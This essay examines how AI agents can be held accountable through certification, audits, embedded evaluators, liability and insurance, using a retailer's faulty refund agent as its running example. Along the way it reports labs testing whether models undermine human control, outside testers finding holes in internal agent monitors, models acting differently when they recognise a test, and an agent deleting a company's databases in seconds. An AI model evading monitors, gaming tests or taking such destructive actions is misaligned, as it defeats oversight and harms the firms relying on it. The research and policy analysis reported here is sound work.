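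CompliancePoint estimates that an organisation with AI governance already in place may need five to ten weeks to get certified. At 200 refunds an hour, the retailer's agent would issue between 168,000 and 336,000 refunds in that time.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, applies to an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and risk assessments by which it runs its AI. AIUC-1, by contrast, certifies the agent itself, according to Fini, an AI vendor. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the management system to be documented, and accredited certifiers examine it in an initial audit and later surveillance audits. The retailer could therefore pass an ISO/IEC 42001 audit without the auditor sending the agent any hostile messages.

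### What a certificate proves a week later

An AIUC-1 certificate is evidence of how one version of an agent performed on a particular set of tests. Suppose the retailer receives its certificate on Thursday and uploads the new returns policy on Friday. The test results are still accurate, but they describe an agent the retailer no longer runs. An update to the model or a new tool can have the same effect. Some changes are harmless, but the retailer can't be sure which ones without testing again.

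Reviews of model providers go out of date in the same way. METR published its review of Anthropic's February risk report in May. Anthropic had already announced Claude Mythos Preview by then, as Trout and colleagues mention. The review covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and METR states that it does not apply to Mythos.

AIUC-1 deals with change partly by requiring new technical tests every quarter, and AIUC updates the standard just as often. A fault can still continue for weeks between tests, and the next test would have to include damaged goods to find the fault in the refund case.

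The retailer's eventual remedy, testing each new policy text on old cases, would work much better here. With one refund in twenty wrong, the chance that a random sample of 60 cases contains at least one error is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could check whether the retailer requires such tests and whether staff run them. So although this audit never tests the agent, it might protect the retailer from this fault better than the other standard's audit, which does. It offers much less protection against an attacker who finds a weakness nobody at the retailer had thought of.

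### Who checks the auditors

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits its auditors, runs the technical tests and sells insurance for AI agents. It has a reason to test honestly, because it can lose money if an agent it insures fails. But it also benefits when more companies adopt the standard, so it has a reason not to make certification too hard. With ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, separate accreditation bodies oversee the certifiers.

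A company seeking an AIUC-1 certificate chooses its own auditor. According to a consultancy's February 2026 listing on AWS's marketplace, only one outside organisation was accredited to audit against AIUC-1, and an auditor could not also help the client prepare. Sensiba has since received provisional accreditation, and the British standards body BSI advertises certification in its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Having more auditors shortens queues but also lets companies look for a lenient one.

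In the wider market for AI assurance, too, buyers have no general accreditation scheme to show them which firms do good work. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that 524 firms in the country sold AI assurance goods or services in 2024, 84 of them as specialists. Trout and colleagues list accreditation of third-party auditors among the things the industry still has to build.

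New York City began to enforce Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest one. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and still comply.

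Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers may still have complied with the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so, which means an outsider who finds no report can't tell a violation from an exemption.

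Enforcement didn't resolve the uncertainty. In 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office examined the city's enforcement work. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors identified at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The results differed this widely even though hiring tools are simpler to audit than agents, since the law prescribes the calculation.

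### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee-like access". Both companies later signed a voluntary White House accord that includes outside evaluation.

In negotiations over publication, Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' reports as late as 5 October, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this was not an accurate account of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports. Trade secrets make the question of editorial control hard to settle, because an evaluator may need to know how a company trained a model to judge the model's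 risks.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

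Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest of three access levels, which limits evaluators to narrow investigations and requires Anthropic's approval to publish. In September, Anthropic named its first evaluator, Accenture, which does the work through its AI business Faculty. Anthropic pays for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

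OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. The assessors have published some of their own terms, including in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
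|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Needs OpenAI's involvement for substantive talks with staff who are not pre-approved |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), including cases that existing monitors missed | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
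| Transluce | Spends six weeks, from early December, examining OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyses the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

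The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but objects that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He also quotes an unusual rule that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

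Assessors can publish a good deal about the limits of their work. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot and will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also report which requests for access OpenAI declined, information that ordinary audit reports rarely include.

### Earlier detection or a better account afterwards

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks to spot dangerous risks in time, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. If the comparison holds, evaluators should detect risks sooner as well as write better reports.

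The case for earlier detection is strongest for faults that develop during training. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. An evaluator with access to training records and internal use could find a problem months before release. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

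Evaluators can also improve the company's own monitoring. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of agents, and that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. If the companies fix them, their monitors could catch misbehaviour when no evaluator is present. This is probably the most direct way for outsiders to help companies detect misbehaviour sooner, although neither exercise measured how much time a fix would save.

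Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team of six will spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. He notes that banks have larger teams of examiners and decades of experience with the process. An incident that unfolds over a few hours will usually be over before an evaluator opens the relevant log. An evaluator who notices a fault in time must still persuade the company to act.

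Deployers gain even less from these arrangements. The METR team at Anthropic has no access to customer data, so it wouldn't see a retailer's new returns policy or the wrong refunds that followed. It might discover that a model tends to misread policy documents, and Anthropic could then fix the model for every retailer. But if the developer's software had passed on only half the document, nobody at Anthropic would have a reason to look for the fault.

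## The case for holding firms to account after the harm

A retailer would have a reason to look for faults in its refund agent if it expected to pay for the harm they caused. After-the-fact accountability depends on that expectation. Compensation may come years after a harmful action, but a firm that expects to pay it can take precautions before it switches the agent on.

This answers part of the objection about speed. The retailer had plenty of time to decide how much the agent could refund, who could upload a returns policy and who could cut off its access to payments, because it made those decisions weeks before anything went wrong. If fear of a lawsuit leads the retailer to install a pre-execution check, liability has produced real-time control without anyone going to court. On this view the firm should choose the safeguards, because it knows its own business and will pay if it chooses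 badly.

### Why a firm would take care before anyone sues

*Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out the standard economic model. A firm spends *x* on care, and the more it spends, the lower the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The total expected cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, so its expected cost is also *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. The level of care that minimizes the firm's cost is therefore also the best for society.

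Under the negligence rule, which is more common, a firm pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. If the court sets that standard at the best level, the firm will meet it, because meeting it costs less than paying for accidents. In the ideal case, courts find no firm negligent, so no firm pays damages. A low number of lawsuits could therefore mean that liability is working well, but it could also mean that victims can't sue.

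The ideal case assumes that courts and firms know enough, that victims sue, and that firms can pay. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: knowledge of the risk, ability to pay, the chance of escaping a lawsuit, and administrative cost.

### Shavell's four factors

Liability has an advantage when a firm knows more about its risks than a regulator does. A regulator writing a rule to prevent the wrong refunds would have had to foresee that an agent might misread a clause about damaged goods. A court can count the wrong refunds afterwards and examine how the new policy went live. Under strict liability, it needs to establish only who caused the harm and how large it was. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, argues similarly that a tax on a risky activity can't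 reflect everything that affects the expected harm, while a court needs to assess only the harm that occurred.

This advantage is smaller for AI agents than for many older risks, because the firm may not understand its agent either. Strict liability still gives the firm a reason to learn about the agent by testing it. Negligence is harder to apply, because a court has to decide how much care the firm should have taken, and there is little settled practice for agents. Shavell notes that courts' mistakes about this can lead firms to take too much care as well as too little.

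A firm's ability to pay limits how much liability can deter it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets, who will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. Such a person has too little reason to be careful or to avoid the risky activity altogether. Another example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. A startup whose AI agent moves other companies' money could also cause losses far larger than its assets.

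A firm also has less to fear if victims are unlikely to sue. A seller who lost $50 to a wrong refund won't spend $500 on a lawsuit, and the retailer knows this. In Shavell's example, the firm could prevent the harm completely by spending a hundredth of what the harm would cost, but it doesn't, because suing would cost the victim more than the harm.

For larger losses, courts can raise damages to make up for the chance that a firm escapes liability. If a firm has a probability *q* of being held liable for harm *h*, damages of *h* ÷ *q* make its expected payment *h*. For example, if a firm has a 50% chance of being held liable for $10 million of harm, the court would have to award $20 million, which only works if the firm can pay that much.

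Liability can also give firms a reason to destroy evidence or avoid creating it. Trout and colleagues report that insurers and policyholders sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and that firms hide forensic findings that might show negligence. Their evidence comes from cyber insurance, but they see no reason why AI would be different. Hiding findings makes a firm more likely to escape liability and keeps other firms from learning about the fault. Trout and colleagues therefore want disclosure requirements for severe incidents and an anonymous database for voluntary reports.

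It is harder to say whether liability or regulation costs less to administer. Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits and settlements cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But these costs arise only when somebody suffers harm, while a regulator has to supervise careful firms too. If supervising each of 1,000 deployers costs $20,000 a year, regulation costs $20 million a year to administer. Liability would cost less as long as victims received less than about $20 million a year.

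Shavell concludes from these costs that compensating victims can't by itself justify the liability system, because ordinary insurance can do that much more cheaply than courts can. The justification has to come largely from the harm the system prevents.

### What a firm expects to pay

A short formula shows how much of the incentive survives. After a harmful event, the present value of the firm's expected payment is

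*E* = *q* × min(*H*, *A*) ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵀ

Here *q* is the chance that the firm is held liable, *H* is the harm, and *A* is the money available to pay for it (the firm's assets plus any insurance cover). min(*H*, *A*) is the smaller of the two. The discount rate *r* measures how much less the firm cares about a payment for each year of delay, and *T* is the number of years until it pays.

Consider a young payments company whose agent causes $10 million of harm to other businesses. The company has $4 million in assets, no insurance, and a 50% chance of being held liable. It discounts future payments at 8% a year and would pay after three years:

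*E* = 0.5 × $4 million ÷ 1.08³ ≈ $1.59 million.

The company therefore expects to pay about 16 cents for each dollar of harm. A safeguard that costs $240,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of such an event from 5% to 1% would prevent $400,000 of expected harm a year, so it would be worth buying. The table shows whether the company would buy it under strict liability.

| What weakens the incentive | Expected payment after the event | Yearly saving from the safeguard | Does the company buy it? |
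|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 million | $400,000 | Yes |
| Three-year delay only | $7.94 million | $317,500 | Yes |
| 50% chance of escape only | $5 million | $200,000 | No |
| Assets of $4 million only | $4 million | $160,000 | No |
| All three | $1.59 million | $63,500 | No |

Delay weakens the company's incentive the least in this example. At a discount rate of 8%, it would take a delay of nine years to weaken the incentive as much as a 50% chance of escape does, and almost twelve years to match the effect of the company's limited assets. A court can also offset delay by adding interest to the award. At 8% interest, a $10 million award grows to about $12.6 million after three years, which is worth $10 million to the company today.

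Interest doesn't help when the company can't pay the full award. With only $4 million, it would pay $4 million whether the court awarded $10 million or $12.6 million. So in the full example, *E* would stay at $1.59 million.

Delay also does more harm than the table suggests if the firm is impatient. A startup that discounts the future at 30% a year would value a $10 million payment due in three years at $4.55 million, so it would refuse the safeguard. Even with 8% interest on the award, the safeguard would save the startup only about $229,000 a year, slightly less than it costs.

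Delay can also reduce the other terms. Logs disappear, which lowers *q*, and a struggling company may spend what it has, which lowers *A*. If the payments company has a one-in-five chance each year of closing and leaving nothing behind, it has only a 51% chance of surviving until the judgment, and its expected payment falls to about $810,000. Escape and insolvency matter more than delay for an established firm, but for a fragile one a long delay makes both more likely.

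### When a firm has nothing left to lose

Capping liability at the company's assets, *A*, particularly weakens its incentive to stop an agent quickly. Say the company owns $4 million and its agent causes $1 million of damage an hour. Stopping the agent after five hours instead of ten would save other businesses $5 million, but the company would owe $4 million either way. The company may still want to stop the agent sooner to protect its reputation, if it expects to stay in business.

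Economists have found conditions in which firms that can't pay in full for the harm they cause take too much care. One reason is that some of the money they spend on precautions would otherwise have gone to victims. But *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this never happens with precautions that only reduce the size of the harm. Faster detection and stopping are such precautions, so such a firm will not overspend on them.

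The negligence rule can keep a firm careful at a lower level of assets than strict liability can. Shavell shows that the incentive is stronger because a firm that takes proper care pays nothing. Leaving delay and escape aside, the safeguard would save a company with $5 million in assets $200,000 a year under strict liability. Under the negligence rule it would save $250,000, enough to cover its cost, because the company would no longer pay for the accidents that still happen.

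Those remaining accidents cost $100,000 a year on average. Under the negligence rule the victims bear that loss, so the company can ignore it when deciding whether to run ten agents or a thousand. Strict liability makes a solvent firm count this cost, which is an important advantage if the main question is how widely to deploy agents.

### How insurance brings the payment forward

Insurance can turn an uncertain payment in three years into a premium now. In Shavell's model, an insurer that can observe a firm's care sets the premium at the expected harm. For full cover of a $10 million loss, the payments company would pay $500,000 a year without the safeguard and $100,000 with it, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. The company would save $400,000 in premiums this year by having the safeguard, so it would buy one. The insurer could also make the safeguard a condition of cover.

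The company may not want the policy, though, because it has only $4 million to lose. If it bought $10 million of cover, 60% of the premium would pay for losses that it could otherwise leave to its victims. Shavell finds that under strict liability, firms below a certain level of assets buy no cover even if they dislike risk. The companies whose behaviour an insurer could improve most may therefore stay uninsured.

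A company that buys insurance may become less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. If the insurer can't tell whether a safeguard is in place, installing one won't lower the company's premium. Shavell expects insurers to find it easier to check physical safety devices than behaviour, such as how well a utility trains the operators of its nuclear plant. Similarly, an insurer can more easily check that an AI agent has a spending limit than that the employee on night duty reads the alerts.

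Insurers can limit moral hazard with a deductible, but some governments have taken stronger measures. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently because officials feared it would weaken deterrence, and according to Shavell, similar fears delayed its sale for decades in many other countries. He concludes that allowing it is usually better for society, at least when firms can pay for the harm they do. We need evidence to know whether insurers make their customers safer in practice, because the model allows either result, depending on what insurers can observe.

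### Harm that nobody can undo or pay for

The prospect of paying damages can persuade a solvent company to prevent even an irreversible harm, such as a death. Trout and colleagues think that wrongful death lawsuits over AI could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars, partly because the defendants have so much money. The largest AI companies can pay that, but no payment can make the victims whole, which is the weakness of after-the-fact accountability in such cases.

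Deterrence breaks down when the harm exceeds what the firm can pay. Insurance raises the amount available, but Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and virtually none above that. They compare the lower range to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty software update caused estimated US losses in the tens of billions of dollars. Their examples for the upper range are the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost the United States roughly $150 billion, and the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost around $20 trillion.

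The $50 billion figure is what the market might be able to cover, but nobody can buy a policy that large today. Munich Re advertises a limit of $50 million, a thousandth of that amount. Trout and colleagues hope that large companies will be able to assemble billions of dollars in cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate.

A model provider with $100 billion available would pay the same for a $500 billion disaster as for a $5 trillion one. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of Trout's co-authors, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. If he is right, ordinary liability leaves most of the expected harm unaddressed.

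Supporters of liability disagree about how large a role it should play. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have argued that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the core policy problem, which in Shavell's model is that a company can impose a risk on outsiders without paying for it. For the gravest risks, Shavell's view in 1983 was closer to that of van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung. He thought that regulation should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment, and that liability should mainly control ordinary risks.

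### Remedies that could strengthen deterrence

Governments could require firms to buy insurance before they deploy certain agents. The requirement would apply to the payments company that prefers to stay uninsured, and it would increase the money available to victims. Shavell finds that if insurers can observe how much care firms take, the requirement leads firms to take the right amount. If insurers can't, fully insured firms take no care, which is worse than leaving them uninsured with their own assets at risk.

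Requiring firms to hold minimum assets or liability insurance can also keep useful firms out of the market, Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. The asset requirement is the blunter of the two. In one of Shavell's examples, a chemical plant could cause losses of several million dollars, but accidents are so rare that the expected loss is only about $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude an operator with less than that, even if it were willing and able to pay the $100,000. An insurance requirement would let that operator in if it could pay the premium.

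Weil proposes strict liability, insurance requirements that rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks, according to an event announcement from Harvard College (2026). Insurance requirements alone aren't enough for the worst disasters, because a government can't make companies buy cover that nobody sells.

The punitive damages would apply to smaller incidents that reveal a much larger risk. Courts normally set damages by the harm that occurred. Weil wants the company to pay also for the catastrophe that could have occurred, while the company still exists and has money. Suppose a certain kind of failure leads to one $100 billion catastrophe for every 10,000 smaller incidents that end up in court. Adding $10 million to the damages for each smaller incident would make companies pay, on average, for the catastrophe as well. They would then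 have a reason to prevent it even though they could never pay for it afterwards.

This is the most direct proposal for restoring deterrence, but it depends on the number of smaller incidents per catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. If there were only 1,000 for each catastrophe, the right addition would be $100 million instead of $10 million. A court would have to choose between such estimates without any record of the catastrophe. The method also fails if the first serious incident is the catastrophe.

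Companies could respond to liability by preventing the incidents that lead to lawsuits and leaving the larger danger alone. A company might stop its agents from deleting customers' files without making them any less useful to someone planning a biological attack. In the discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that liability could give companies strong incentives to eliminate such warning shots without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore base damages heavily on how closely the two are linked, making them high when preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk and low when a company could fix one without affecting the other.

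US law would have to change first. In the same post, Weil says courts currently require proof of negligence and greatly limit punitive damages, and he admits his proposals are much more controversial than his account of existing law. He wants to expand punitive damages, but Trout and colleagues note that limiting or barring them would make liability easier to insure. Some US rules forbid insurance against punitive damages, so the company bears the cost, but its insurer has less reason to prevent the incident.

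Lawmakers could also extend liability to a richer company that has some control over the agent. If the payments company can't pay, its victims might recover damages from the model provider. Shavell expects this to reduce risk to the extent that the richer company has its own money at stake and can control the poorer one's actions. A provider can refuse customers or limit what its models do. It has much less control over a deployer's passwords or returns policy, so making it pay for harm caused by failures in those areas would compensate victims but prevent few mistakes.

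Trout and colleagues suggest that the leading AI companies form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its policyholders, to cover each other against catastrophes. Each member would help pay for the others' failures and would therefore have a reason to insist on inspections. US nuclear operators have a similar mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges lower premiums to plants that do well in the industry's own safety inspections.

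A mutual insurer, owned by the AI companies it covers, would strengthen deterrence as long as those companies were willing to penalise each other. But it would have few members, and because their systems are similar, it would risk having to cover losses at several of them at once. Its funds would also be limited to what its members could contribute.

### Remedies that mainly fund compensation

An insurer sells catastrophe bonds to investors and pays them a high return. If a specified catastrophe occurs, the investors lose some or all of their money, and the insurer uses it to pay claims. The money is available immediately because investors provide all of it in advance, but this also makes the cover expensive. According to Trout and colleagues, these bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

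In theory, a catastrophe bond could also deter recklessness. If investors demanded a higher return from a reckless AI company's insurer, the insurer could pass that cost on to the company. But investors would need to know which companies were reckless, and AI companies know far more about their own systems than investors do. Without that information, a bond pays for damage but does little to prevent it. Trout and colleagues conclude that the bonds can't replace standards, underwriting and audits.

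Only governments have enough money for losses far above $50 billion. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the US system for nuclear accidents has three layers. Private insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. The first two layers keep some of the cost with the industry. The third makes more money available to victims but gives a plant operator no extra reason to be careful.

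A state backstop can weaken deterrence if companies get it for free. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government created a programme to share insurers' losses from terrorism. Trout and colleagues describe it as a straight subsidy and report evidence that it led to moral hazard. They still prefer an explicit backstop to an improvised rescue, because companies already expect the government to step in after a large enough disaster. A government that commits in advance can demand premiums and security measures, which could restore some of the incentive to prevent harm that the promise of a rescue takes away.

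## The case for insurers monitoring agents throughout the policy

An insurer can reward a careful company only if it knows how careful the company is, and it learns this only once a year if it relies on a questionnaire. Supporters of continuous monitoring want the insurer to monitor an agent throughout the policy and change the terms when the risk changes. Unlike a court, the insurer could then act before anyone is harmed, and nobody would have to examine each of the agent's actions in advance.

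### Why one look a year is too few

Suppose the retailer applies for insurance in January and describes its refund agent truthfully. By March the agent runs on a newer model. By June it can also issue store credit, and by September the manager who used to review large refunds has stopped reading them. The insurer's file describes the agent as it was in January until the policy comes up for renewal.

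In an article on Mondaq, the law firm Browne Jacobson argues that insurers should monitor agents throughout the policy. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, adds that agents leave a thin audit trail and don't behave the same way every time. Even a well-timed inspection therefore captures only a sample of an agent's behavior.

### Frequent audits first, telemetry later

Trout and colleagues expect monitoring to develop in two stages, as it did in cyber insurance. The first would rely on audits similar to those for an AIUC-1 certificate, with time to fix problems, new technical tests about every quarter and a full examination every year.

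The tests can include chaos testing, in which testers introduce faults to see how a system copes. At the retailer, they might give the agent only half the returns policy. This would show whether the agent stops and asks for the rest, as a well-designed one would, or carries on issuing refunds, a sign of bad design.

This stage takes a lot of work by design. Trout and colleagues hope insurers will learn from it which controls reduce losses and which tests predict claims. Nobody knows much about either yet. Sasha Romanosky of the research organisation RAND, one of Trout's co-authors, told Reuters that the AI industry is still discovering what security controls its systems need.

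Trout works for AIUC, a startup that would profit if insurers adopted this plan. Two of his co-authors, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, are on its founding team, according to Fortune (2025).

In the second stage, model providers and cloud companies would send insurers telemetry about their customers' agents. These providers already hold much of this data, so the deployer would have less to do. The table lists some of the data Trout and colleagues have in mind and applies it to the retailer's faulty weekend.

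| Data | What an insurer could learn | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the agent has changed since its last test | No change |
| Tool calls | Which tools the agent uses, in what order, and how often it takes high-impact actions | Slightly more refunds than usual |
| Blocked requests and filter settings | Whether the provider's content filter is on and how often it blocks something | Nothing unusual, because a refund request looks harmless |
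| Human approvals | Whether the agent stops for approval where it should | Nothing unusual, because refunds up to $200 need no approval |
| Types of output | Whether the agent has moved into new kinds of work | Still customer service |

Only the tool calls give the insurer a chance of noticing the fault. Suppose the agent would normally refuse the ten refunds an hour that it now wrongly grants, so the total rises from 190 to 200 an hour. If refunds arrive at random around a steady average, the normal fluctuation over *n* hours is about √(190*n*). The increase of 10*n* exceeds three times that fluctuation after about 17 hours, at 11 a.m. on Saturday, which is much earlier than 10 a.m. on Monday. But real refunds also vary with the day and the season, so an insurer would probably need longer or have to accept false alarms.

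An insurer that collects telemetry also has to judge its quality. Browne Jacobson expects monitoring to become a minimum requirement, with a higher deductible, a lower sublimit or no policy for companies that lack it. The firm warns insurers against asking only whether a company monitors its agents, because the company would answer yes even if its monitoring missed most faults.

### What an insurer can do with an alert

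The mildest response is a warning. In October 2026, Cowbell began offering its cyber policyholders a version of this called Risk Advisor. According to Hinton (2026), in *Cowbell Wants The Cyber Policy Out Of The Drawer*, Risk Advisor is an AI agent that combines the insurer's ratings, alerts and security findings for each business into a ranked list of repairs, with the evidence for each. Cowbell's example customer is a manufacturer with 40 employees and no security specialists, which might otherwise not know where to start.

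The insurer could go further and require a repair by a certain date. Trout and colleagues propose charging companies that ignore the problem a higher premium or declining to renew their policies. Suspending cover mid-policy would be harsher still, and the contract would have to give the insurer that right from the start.

None of these measures stops the agent. A warning at 11 a.m. on Saturday would limit the retailer's loss to about $8,500 if an employee on weekend duty could cut off the agent's access immediately, but it would save nothing if nobody could do so before Monday afternoon.

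It's unclear whether the insurer should have the power to intervene itself. Cutting off the refund agent would also stop about 190 legitimate refunds an hour, and the retailer might expect the insurer to pay for a false alarm. The model provider could also block the agent, but it doesn't know the returns policy. The retailer is better placed to decide, provided it has someone available. Even then, some failures happen too quickly for anyone to act on an alert. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's databases in nine seconds.

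### Pricing an agent by what it does

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose a method called trace-economic underwriting in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*. It sets premiums from an agent's traces, the records of its tool calls and messages. Its unit is one episode, in which one customer's agent carries out one task, because the same model can be harmless in a test environment and very expensive in a payment system.

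The method first scores every action in the trace. It takes a weighted sum of four features: how much the action could affect, how uncertain it is, when it occurs, and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. It then multiplies that sum by the action's irreversibility, which ranges from 0 for reading a file to 1 for permanent deletion, so reading files adds nothing to the risk. A formula converts the scores into a chance of failure, and the customer's assets and policy terms determine how much the insurer might have to pay.

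The premium is

*P* = (1 + *θ*) × E[*L*] + *λ* × CVaR₉₅(*L*),

where E[*L*] is the expected loss to the insurer and CVaR₉₅(*L*) is the average of the worst 5% of losses. The insurer chooses *θ* and *λ* to set how much it charges for each.

One of the paper's examples is a coding agent that repairs a program and then converts a company's live database in ten steps. Eight of the steps change nothing. Step nine, the conversion, overwrites live records without a trial run and scores 0.621, while the average over all ten steps is only 0.070. The method gives the average a weight of 60% and the dangerous step 40%, for a total of 0.290, which it converts into a 22% chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The worst 5% of losses average about $18,327. With *θ* at 0.05, *λ* at 0.3 and a $50 administrative charge, the premium is

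1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 ≈ $12,324.

Nobody would pay that much to insure one database job if they could make it safe for less. Xu and colleagues assume elsewhere that an engineer's review of a coding task costs $80. At that price, reviewing the database job would pay for itself if it prevented slightly more than 1% of the expected loss.

The price can also change while the agent works. It starts at a level based on the standard chance of failure for the type of task, here 4.7%, and rises or falls in proportion to the current estimate of that chance. Just before the conversion, the estimate is 5.9%, so the price is about 1.25 times its starting level. At the conversion, it jumps to 4.8 times the starting level. A user could try to avoid the increase by stopping and restarting the agent just before the dangerous step, so Xu and colleagues would charge by the risk at the time of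 the alert.

### How good is the evidence?

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated episodes and 1,000 real records of coding agents. They had no insurance claims to test it on, because no suitable collection exists yet. In the simulation, a single flat price per product differed from the expected loss by $17,700 on average, while trace-based pricing differed by $569.

That improvement is much less impressive than it looks, because the pricing method only had to recover a number that the simulator had already put into the data. The simulator chose each task's true chance of failure, then generated the trace by adding a little random noise to it. Real traces are much harder to read. On 5,000 real coding runs, the method ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An expert review left 295 of 300 labels unchanged,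 which supports the way the method sorts traces, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't confirm the dollar amounts.

Under flat pricing, low-risk customers in the simulation also overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while customers who used agents for financial operations received a subsidy of up to $55,000. When the low-risk customers left, the remaining pool became riskier and the flat premium rose. The amounts can't be realistic, since the simulated customers with the lowest risk had average assets of only $2,000. The direction of the subsidy is much easier to believe, because whenever customers with different expected losses pay the same price, those with lower expected losses subsidize the rest.

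On the 1,000 real traces, the more accurate trace-based premiums left the worst 5% of losses just as large as flat premiums did. Those losses fell by 72%, to an average of $3,069, only when the method also triggered a review or another control before risky actions, which it did in 18.8% of episodes. Under a simpler rule that intervened on every deletion, database operation and financial action, the average was $5,018, even though the rule intervened in 25.7% of episodes. Nobody intervened in these runs. Xu and colleagues assumed how much loss each intervention would prevent, so the comparison between the two rules is more informative than the 72%.

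Better pricing didn't make the insurer safe either. With *λ* at 0.3 and no outside capital or reinsurance (insurance for insurers), premiums covered claims and administration in only 23.8% of simulated portfolios. Raising *λ* to 1.0 increased the share to 79.8%, but fewer customers then bought cover.

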